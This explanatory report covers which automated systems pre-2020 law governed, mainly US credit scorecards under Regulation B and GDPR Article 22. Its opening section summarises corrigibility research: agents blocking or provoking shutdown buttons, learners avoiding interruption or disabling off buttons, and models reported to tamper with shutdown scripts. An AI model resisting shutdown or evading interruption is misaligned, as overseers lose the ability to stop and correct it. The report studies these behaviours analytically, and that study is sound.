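# Kinds of AI systems that pre-2020 rules actually covered

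## What counts as a rule, an AI system and an agent

Long before legislatures wrote laws specifically about artificial intelligence (AI), more general laws applied to many automated systems. By 2019, lenders in the United States had to give reasons when they rejected an applicant based on a credit score. Makers of many kinds of diagnostic software needed clearance from medical regulators. People in the European Union could contest certain decisions that computers made about them without human involvement. These systems ranged from arithmetic that fit on a page to neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers.

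To determine which automated systems were governed by rules adopted by the end of 2019, and how many of those systems were agents, we first need to define "rule", "AI system" and "agent". An agent here is a system that chooses its outputs for their expected effect on a goal. The number of agents matters because much AI safety research concerns agents that might resist correction or shutdown. How far experience with the older systems applies to that problem depends on how many of them were agents of the relevant kind.

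### Rules and the 2019 cut-off

In this report, a pre-2020 rule is a statute, regulation, court ruling or piece of official guidance adopted by 31 December 2019, whether or not it mentions AI. A covered system is an automated system that such a rule made subject to a duty, a limit or a right of challenge. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation counts because it was adopted in 2017, even though it began to apply only in 2021, but the EU's 2024 AI Act does not. The end of 2019 is a convenient cutoff because the big statutes on AI as a category came later, as did the agents built on large language models that now write code and operate software.

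Rules differ in how binding they are. Statutes and the regulations made under them are binding law, and a lender or manufacturer that breaks them risks fines, lawsuits or the loss of permission to sell. In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law or what it expects. The US Food and Drug Administration labels its guidance documents as nonbinding recommendations, but a company that needs the agency's clearance has a strong incentive to follow them. A court ruling binds the parties and, in common-law countries, the lower courts, and it can limit the use of a system that no legislature has considered. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider a risk score at sentencing but not treat it as the deciding factor.

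Most of these rules apply to a use, not a technology. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974, governs lending decisions, and a lender has the same duties under it whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network assesses the applicant. Whether medical device law covers a product depends on what the maker intends it for, such as diagnosis or treatment. Some rules do target a technology, such as San Francisco's 2019 ordinance against the use of facial recognition by city departments. But a rule's name usually doesn't indicate what kind of system it covers. A lending law could cover both an index card with ten questions on it and a program that experiments on its customers, so one has to look at the systems themselves to find the agents.

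### Scores, classifiers, controllers and agents

A score is a number, calculated from data about a person or case, that estimates the chance of some outcome. A credit score, for example, is based on debts and payment history and tracks the chance of default. A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, as a spam filter does when it sorts a message into "junk" or "not junk". A controller repeatedly measures a quantity and acts to bring it to a set target. A thermostat is a very simple controller that reads the temperature and switches the heating on below the target and off above it.

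A chess program is an agent because it chooses moves for their expected results. It works out the positions that could follow from each legal move, estimates its chances of winning from them, and plays the move that leads to the best one. A spam filter isn't an agent, because it labels a message "junk" based on the message's resemblance to other junk and would apply the same label even if nobody ever acted on it.

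A system's output is also separate from the action that follows. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, makes this distinction for language models, whose output becomes an action only through the program that runs them. The distinction also applies to simpler systems. A credit score of 580 is advice when a loan officer reads it on a screen, but if software automatically rejects everyone who scores below 600, the machine is refusing loans, even though the scoring formula is the same.

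### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, brought that word into AI research. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent has incentives by default to resist one. A corrigible system, by their definition, does at least the following:

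1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible as well.

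The argument that a machine would resist being switched off concerns agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. For almost any assignment of numbers, the agent can reach a higher total if it keeps running, because it can do nothing more to raise the total once it is off. It doesn't need to fear death or have any goal about itself. The same reasoning applies to repairs to its goals. If an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, it still uses U to evaluate the planned repair, and therefore rates the repair as a loss.

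Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. If nobody pressed the button, its utility comes from its task. If somebody did, it collects a fixed payoff for shutting down. The difficulty lies in the size of that payoff, which a few made-up numbers can show. Say that if the agent simply gets on with its work, the task is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. It could instead put some effort into blocking the button, which lowers the task's value to 9 and the chance of a press to one in ten. Or it could put the same effort into provoking a press, which also lowers the task's value to 9 but raises the chance to nine in ten. Its expected utility is then:

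| Payoff for shutting down | Get on with the task | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a payoff of 0 for being shut down, the agent blocks the button because 0.9 × 9 is greater than 0.5 × 10. With a payoff of 20, it tries to get itself shut down. This is no better, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do damage until somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues prove a theorem for each failure. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalty for interfering is 0.1 instead of 1, the range narrows to between 9.775 and 10.025.

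In the toy case, it is enough to set the shutdown payoff at 10, the most the task can yield. Outside it, the value of the task changes with the agent's circumstances, so Soares and colleagues try a payoff that adjusts to make shutdown always worth as much as carrying on would have been. That removes the simple incentives to block or provoke shutdown. But the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of value to make sure that the machines it builds can be stopped, and it has a strange incentive to gamble. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent values building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails at 10, because it calculates as though the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place an unpressed button means heads.

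The other obvious patch is a penalty for interfering with the button. Soares and colleagues expect it to fail as well, because it gives the agent a reason to look for kinds of interference that the penalty's wording misses. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed the algorithms proposed by then and found none that met all the 2015 criteria. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the criteria for an agent that maximises its total reward, across a broad class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards.

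For older systems, though, the theorems matter less than a condition that Soares and colleagues attach to them. They write that it is straightforward to program simple and less powerful agents to shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to *consider* disabling the shutdown code, keeping people away from the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. Such an agent can choose among all three columns of the table, while a simpler program has only one, so the size of the payoff doesn't affect what it does.

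Lawmakers have long relied on the simpler kind of machine. Perez recounts that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Only a train's momentum works against its brakes, so the statute's drafters did not have to provide for a locomotive that could model the brakes and act to defeat them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges the default incentive by pointing out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on can serve one while working against others, such as respect for people's preferences. Getting from "survival helps with most goals" to "most agents will resist shutdown" therefore requires further premises about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. This is a fair objection to the argument's generality, but it does not affect the button model. *ShutdownMod*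 (2026) notes that some current models do tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thorstad replies that the behaviour disappeared in a follow-up test on three leading models when the instructions about how to shut down were clearer. The dispute concerns systems that can at least consider resisting shutdown.

### Learners that avoid interruption

There is a lower threshold, which a system can cross without general intelligence. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look at reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to more reward later. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the job its owners care about more. It rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward.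 Leaving aside the walk, the robot averages about 0.5 for going out and 0.6 for staying in, so it learns to stay in. This happens even though the robot has no concept of a shutdown and the owners got the reward function right, because the interruptions change the rewards it learns from.

Staying indoors is harmless enough, but the same mechanism can produce behaviour that looks like sabotage. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe a learning robot that occasionally tries random actions, one of which happens to block access to its off button. That trial runs longer and earns more reward, so the robot comes to favour the action. The action could simply be locking a door, and the robot need not be aware of the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the situation into a small test environment. The agent has to pass through a corridor tile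 that halts it half the time, but it can first take a detour over a button that switches the halting off. Taking the detour gives the highest expected reward.

This can only happen while the program is still learning. Riedl and Harrison trained a simulated robot on a grid with nobody pressing the button, and it then earned 9,967 points per trial. When a simulated human began pressing the button after training had ended, the robot's score fell to 5,655, but it did not try to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong likewise say the real difficulty is with agents that keep learning and adapting in use.

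Even then, the effect of interruptions depends on the learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that did follow, even if an operator forced it, so interruptions lower its estimates for the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. The proof assumes that interruptions override the learner's actions and leave it enough room to explore. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) treats the topic as a subproblem of corrigibility, and it is the more tractable part.

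### A test for agency

All of this assumes that we can recognise an agent, which is harder than the chess example suggests. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, and that description predicts its behaviour well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter criterion, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions affected the world differently.

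A rock may be exactly the right size to block the water in a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a mouse in a row of three squares goes right if cheese usually turns up there. If someone moves the cheese so that it usually turns up on the left, the mouse goes left once it has had a chance to find out.

If the heater in a house were replaced with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. By this test, the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process does pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it generally fails the test on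 its own but passes when taken as one system with its training process.

Courts have dealt with this distinction in another form. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and Perez attributes the scheme to the company's managers and engineers, not to the cars. Courts imposed criminal penalties on the company and on people who worked for it.

The test therefore gives two answers for many systems, depending on whether the boundary includes the process that created them. A stop control is a means, outside the program's own choices, by which a person can halt or override it. For stop controls, the boundary should go around the running system, because that is what someone has to stop. Kenton and colleagues would often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Their view has merit where retraining is frequent. A model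 is fixed between updates whether its owner updates it every five years or every night, but with nightly updates it is close to a learner. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects can appear as decisions instead.

### The four questions

Four questions pull these strands together, and one can put them to any covered system:

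1. Does it act without a person deciding?
2. Does it choose its outputs for their effects?
3. Does it learn from those effects in use?
4. Can it represent and influence its own correction?

The question about whether a person decides separates the score on the loan officer's screen from the automatic cut-off. The question about effects applies the *Discovering Agents* test to the system as it runs. The question about learning in use excludes any locked algorithm, a model that no longer changes once it is in service. The question about correction uses the 2015 threshold, which requires a system to both represent and influence its own correction. The warehouse robot does not meet it, because it influences how often people shut it down but has no internal representation of being shut down.

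Corrigibility in the 2015 sense is a substantive requirement only for systems that choose their outputs for their effects and can represent and influence their own correction (yes to questions 2 and 4). Interruptibility in the 2016 sense is a substantive requirement for systems that choose their outputs for their effects and learn in use (yes to questions 2 and 3). A pocket calculator tolerates its off switch only in a trivial sense, since it has no disposition to do so.

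A system can still be hard to control if the answer to question 4 is no. Carey and Everitt's formal version of corrigibility requires that the system shut down when a person asks, that the person be in a position to ask whenever shutdown would be better, and that shutdown not leave the person worse off. Only the first condition is about obedience, and the other two make sense even for machines that are not agents. For example, a clerk who cannot see how a score was produced does not know when to overrule it, and some devices cause harm when they stop.

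The thermostat acts without a person deciding, but it meets none of the other criteria. The chess program acts alone and chooses its moves for their effects, so it is an agent. An ordinary chess program does not learn during play, and its moves cannot affect its off switch, so nobody has needed to make one corrigible. The warehouse robot acts, chooses and learns, so Orseau and Armstrong's results are useful to its owners. A language-model agent that rewrites the script meant to switch it off can interfere with its own shutdown, which the robot cannot do, and it usually does so without learning during use.

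## Credit scoring under United States lending law

American lenders began using statistical credit scores in the 1950s, decades before anyone would have called them AI. The usual kind is a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about an applicant. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Software now does the adding, but a person could do it by hand.

### How a scorecard works

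The facts come from the application form and from a credit report, the record of a person's debts and payments that a credit bureau keeps. To set the points, a developer takes past borrowers and looks for facts that separate those who repaid from those who defaulted. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) lays out the usual steps. The developer cuts each variable into bins, typically with a separate bin for missing values, and gives each bin a number called its weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the share of all repayers who fall into the bin, divided by the share of all defaulters who do. With invented figures for late payments, it looks like this:

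| Late payments in two years | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 35% | ln 2 = 0.69 | 170 |
| One | 20% | 25% | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | 144 |
| Two or more | 10% | 40% | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | 110 |

Getting from the weights to the points takes two more steps. Logistic regression combines the variables by modelling the logarithm of the odds of repayment (the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default) as a weighted sum:

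ln(odds) = a + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₙwₙ

Each w is the applicant's weight of evidence on one variable. Fitting picks the values of a and the b's that make the past borrowers' actual outcomes most probable. Two variables that carry much the same information, such as late payments on cards and on loans, tend to get smaller b's, so that the score doesn't count the same information twice.

The developer then converts the result to a convenient scale using score = offset + factor × ln(odds). If the lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1 and every additional 20 points to double the odds, the factor is 20/ln 2 = 28.85 and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.86 (without intermediate rounding). Odds of 60 to 1 then give 620 points, and odds of 15 to 1 give 580. About 1.6% of applicants at 620 should default, 3.2% at 600 and 6.3% at 580. The numbers on the scale are a convention. The documentation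 of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1, which leaves the factor unchanged and lowers the offset to 487.12.

Because the log-odds are a sum, the developer can split the score into points for each bin. Suppose the scorecard has four variables, every b is 1, and past borrowers repaid at 30 to 1 overall, so a is ln 30. Each variable starts at 150 points, a quarter of 600, and the applicant's bin adds 28.85 times its weight of evidence. The bin for one late payment lowers this by about 6 points, which gives the 144 in the table.

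A lender sets its cut-off score by weighing the profit from borrowers who repay against the loss from those who default. A lender that earns $100 from each borrower who repays and loses $3,000 on each who defaults breaks even when 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults. If a score of 600 represents those odds, the lender would refuse anyone below it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual practice, in which the lender converts the score to an estimated probability of default and bases the decision on that. Software may apply the cut-off automatically, or a loan officer may review borderline cases.

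### What Regulation B counts as a scoring system

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act at first banned only discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

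Regulation B has defined credit scoring systems for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes one as a system that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. The system may determine whether the applicant is creditworthy on its own or together with other information. The definition applies regardless of the technique used and whether or not a person makes the final decision.

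A narrower category exists for systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
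3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it stops predicting well.

A lender that buys a scoring system must also validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

These four conditions only determine which scoring systems may use age as a predictive factor. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a system that meets them may do so as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Any other system, whether a loan officer's judgment or a badly validated algorithm, is a "judgmental system" and may consider age only to determine some pertinent element of creditworthiness. A lender that leaves age out can therefore use a scorecard that fails all four conditions without breaking this part of the regulation.

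### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B's notice duty has affected the design of credit models more than the definition has. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

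With a scorecard, the lender can read the reasons off the points. Here is an invented applicant who scores 558 against a cut-off of 600:

| Variable | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Highest possible | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments: one | 144 | 158 | 14 | 170 | 26 |
| Credit limits in use: 85% | 120 | 151 | 31 | 175 | 55 |
| Oldest account: 3 years | 139 | 148 | 9 | 180 | 41 |
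| Recent credit applications: none | 155 | 147 | −8 | 155 | 0 |
| Total | 558 | 604 | 46 | 680 | 122 |

The official commentary lets lenders compare an applicant's points with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. Under the first comparison, the letter would list heavy use of credit limits, then the late payment, then the short credit history. A comparison with the highest possible points would put the short history ahead of the late payment. So even with a formula this simple, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal depend partly on whom it compares the applicant with.

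Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for denying credit, but not to search for the best change an applicant could make to reverse the decision. For example, an applicant who is 42 points short of approval could gain 55 points by paying down card balances. A clean payment record would add only 26 points and an older account 41, so neither would be enough on its own. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) shows that a scorecard is small and simple enough for a computer to search efficiently for the best change.

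The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the data used to calculate credit scores. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in their reports, and must usually investigate a consumer's dispute within 30 days. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must name the bureau, explain that the bureau didn't make the decision, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Since 2011 the lender has also had to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it.

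The Act's accuracy duty covers the facts in the file, not the quality of the prediction. If the late payment in the example belonged to a stranger with the same name, the bureau would have to remove it, and the score would rise to 584. The duty would not address the problem if late payments were a poor predictor of default.

### What machine learning changed

In a scorecard, the points for one variable don't depend on the others. Many machine-learning models drop that restriction, which often lets them predict better but makes the reasons for a score harder to extract. Suppose that a late payment alone lowers the score by 30 points and heavy card use alone lowers it by 10, but the two together lower it by 80. The late payment accounts for 30 of the 80 points if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second. A common convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over all the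 orders and assigns 50 points to the late payment and 30 to the card use. This convention is reasonable, but other attribution methods can rank the same reasons differently.

The CFPB's early approach was permissive. In September 2017 it sent its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending company whose model used education and employment history alongside credit data. CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company over this model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart reported on its lending and compliance. In 2019 the CFPB published results from the company's testing. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. In 2022 Upstart asked to end a successor letter so that it could change the model without waiting for the CFPB's review.

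In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason listed on the CFPB's sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop probably has to be more specific than "purchasing history". Both circulars applied the existing notice rule to models that make it harder to satisfy, without creating a new duty.

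That rule helps explain why the scorecard has lasted. According to *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an online textbook chapter, every large bank uses one somewhere in its lending process, partly because it is easy to explain in a refusal letter. Some researchers look for a compromise between scorecards and machine learning. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) starts from a logistic scorecard and uses machine learning on what the scorecard misses, to score people with little credit history. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) fits a cubic curve that converts a machine-learning score to an existing scale of odds and points. The output then looks like a scorecard's, but the reasons for a score are no easier to find.

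### Disparate impact

A lender can keep race and sex out of a model and still refuse one group far more often than another. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a model approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B, so group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's. Under a disparate-impact claim, which Regulation B called the "effects test", a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the lender intended the disparity. The lender can defend the model by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The defence fails if another method would meet that need about as well with less disparity. If a second model approved 550 from group A and 470 from group B, the same total, with the same default rate, the lender would struggle to justify keeping the first.

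From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended the effects test to apply to credit, and the commentary warned that neutral factors in scoring systems could be open to challenge. The CFPB removed both statements in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

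The legal dispute is about whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under statutes whose text refers to the consequences of actions, and the CFPB finds no such language in the Act. In its view, the Federal Reserve relied only on committee reports in 1977. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the Court pointed to the same phrase when it first recognised disparate-impact claims in employment law in 1971. On policy, the CFPB worries that lenders afraid of liability will consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. Opponents of the rule argued that the effects test matters more as lenders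 turn to AI.

On credit scores, opponents of the 2026 rule have the stronger policy argument. Intent is a workable standard for a loan officer, but a statistical model has no motives, and its developers can honestly report that they only wanted to predict default. It is more useful to look at outcomes and ask whether a fairer model would predict default as well. Under the 2026 rule, the federal lending regulation no longer provides for that check, but the courts decide what the statute itself means.

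Two lawsuits challenge the revised rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Four organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* notes that one of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced the second case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The revised rule was still in effect on 8 November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

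Whatever the outcome of those cases, NCLC points out that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, which also covered Facebook's housing advertisements, and that some state laws allow such claims for other loans. The 2026 rule did not change lenders' duty to give reasons.

### Guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors worried instead that a bank might lose money by relying on a bad credit model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and known as SR 11-7, defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical ideas to turn data into numerical estimates. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version for the banks it supervises, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), lists credit underwriting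 among the uses of models. It divides a model into an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. A scorecard easily fits this description, in which no component takes an action.

According to SR 11-7, a model can cause harm if it contains errors, or if it is sound but people misuse it, for instance by applying it to customers unlike those in its data. The main remedy is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it, and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should review each model at least once a year and compare its forecasts with what happened.

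Suppose such a review finds that applicants who scored 600 repaid at odds of 15 to 1 instead of 30 to 1, and that the odds have halved at every other score too. Each applicant is now as risky as the scale indicates for a score 20 points lower. The bank can raise the cut-off to 620 immediately and rebuild the scorecard later.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It narrows the term "model" to complex quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A fitted scorecard probably still counts because its points come from a statistical model, even though using it takes only addition.

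The bank supervisors' new guidance on models also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly, but it still covers other AI models. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### The four questions for a credit score

A lender can apply a credit score cut-off automatically or leave the decision to a person. American lending law requires the lender to give reasons either way. The distinction matters more in Europe, although the EU's top court held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

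A credit scorecard estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and does not choose its outputs for their effects. If a lender decided to lend only to people scoring below 600, the scorecard would still give each applicant the same score as before. The lender has the goal and sets the cut-off to serve it. Software that tried different interest rates on customers and kept the most profitable would choose its outputs for their effects, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply to it just as it does to the scorecard.

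An ordinary scorecard also doesn't learn in use. It is a locked algorithm until its developers refit it, and its past decisions affect the next version only through the data. Those data lack repayment outcomes for people the lender refused, so developers have to estimate how they would have behaved, which can carry old mistakes into the new scorecard. The fitting procedure still rewards accurate prediction rather than approvals or refusals.

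A scorecard can't represent or influence its own correction. It assigns points to binned facts about applicants and has no variable for the validation team, the annual review or its own replacement. Its errors can go unnoticed for years, especially while the economy is good and few people default. This is a serious oversight problem, but the scorecard does nothing to cause it.

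## Automated decisions under European data protection law

European data protection law, unlike American lending law, has a special rule for decisions that a computer makes alone. Since May 2018, that rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Banks, employers and public authorities must all follow it.

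### From personality profiles to any automated decision

The rule began in France, where a data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. Companies and public authorities could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People also had the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

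Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. The right covered decisions that significantly affected the person and were based on processing intended to evaluate something about them, such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The directive allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Each country had to write the directive into its own law, and the results differed. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 1998 let people notify an organisation in writing that it must not make such decisions about them by computer alone.

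The GDPR, adopted in 2016, applies directly in every member state. Article 22 no longer requires the automated processing to evaluate the person. Such evaluation, which the GDPR calls profiling, is now only one example of the processing it covers. The article also added an exception for explicit consent and tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A company that breaches the article can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

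### The tests in order

The main official guide to Article 22 is *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), known as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up mostly of national data protection regulators, issued the final version in February 2018. Article 22 works as a sequence of tests, and the table shows how they apply to three cases.

| Test | Automatic refusal of an online loan | Speeding fine from a camera | Credit score passed to a clerk |
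|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the refusal | Yes, the fine | Yes, the clerk's answer, and possibly the score itself |
| Is it based solely on automated processing? | Yes, if nobody assesses the case first | Yes, if software issues the fine unchecked | No, if the clerk really considers the case |
| Does it have legal or similarly significant effects? | Yes, similarly significant | Yes, a legal duty to pay | Yes, as for the automatic refusal |
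| Which exception could apply? | Necessary for a contract, or explicit consent | Authorised by law | None needed for the clerk's decision |
| Which safeguards follow? | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a right to contest | Those in the authorising law | The GDPR's general rules |

The standard case is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which Recital 71, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, gives as an example. The hard part for the bank is qualifying for an exception. To rely on the one for contracts, it has to show that automating the decision is necessary, and the Working Party says that it isn't if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Whether automation is necessary can depend on volume. A lender with 20,000 applications a day would need 625 clerks working eight-hour days to spend 15 minutes on each. A lender with 40 a day would need two, so it would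 have trouble arguing that it had to use software. Either lender could ask applicants for explicit consent instead, but consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if there is no other way to apply.

If the contract or consent exception applies, an applicant can still get a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The Working Party suggests putting a link to an appeals process in the message that delivers the decision, with a named contact and a deadline for the review.

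For the speeding fine, imagine a camera that measures a car's speed and software that reads the number plate, looks up the owner and sends out a fine. The Working Party uses speed cameras to show that an automated decision needn't involve profiling. If everyone who drives at 65 in a 50 zone pays €100, the system doesn't evaluate the driver. If it looks at a driver's record and charges repeat offenders €200, it is profiling. The flat fine would probably have fallen outside the 1995 Directive, because the software evaluates nothing personal. Under Article 22 it makes no difference, and both fines need a law that authorises them and protects the driver's rights. (Where police handle speeding as a crime, the EU's separate directive on police data applies, with a similar rule.)

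The effects test excludes many automated decisions, including most targeted advertising. Legal effects include the loss of a contract or a housing benefit, or refusal of entry to a country. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the Working Party lists decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places as likely to qualify. One of its examples is a card company that cuts a customer's credit limit based on the behaviour of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores.

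### When a human counts

According to the Working Party, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve the computer's results. If that person has no actual influence on the results, the decision is still solely automated. Meaningful involvement requires a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who should consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, a risk study that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

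These criteria are sensible but hard to check from outside. Suppose software recommends refusing 500 applicants and a clerk confirms all 500 refusals. The clerk may have approved them without reviewing them, or the software may have been right every time. It helps to know whether the clerk saw the whole application or only the score, how long the clerk spent on each case, and what happens to clerks who disagree with the software. A bank could also insert some files with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the clerk catches.

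Courts have examined whether staff had a real role in the decision. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as solely automated.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 gives people a "right", which they would normally have to invoke. If that holds here, a bank may refuse loans automatically and needs a clerk only for applicants who object. If Article 22 is instead a prohibition, the bank breaks the law with its first automatic refusal, even if nobody complains, unless an exception applies.

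Supporters of the first reading can point to the article's place in a chapter on the rights of individuals, and to Article 12 of the GDPR, which refers to people exercising their rights under Articles 15 to 22. The 1995 Directive also called it a right, and the UK had treated it as one for individuals to invoke. On the practical side, they can argue that plenty of applicants would be happy with an answer in ten seconds, and that a bank could then reserve its clerks for those who want a person to decide.

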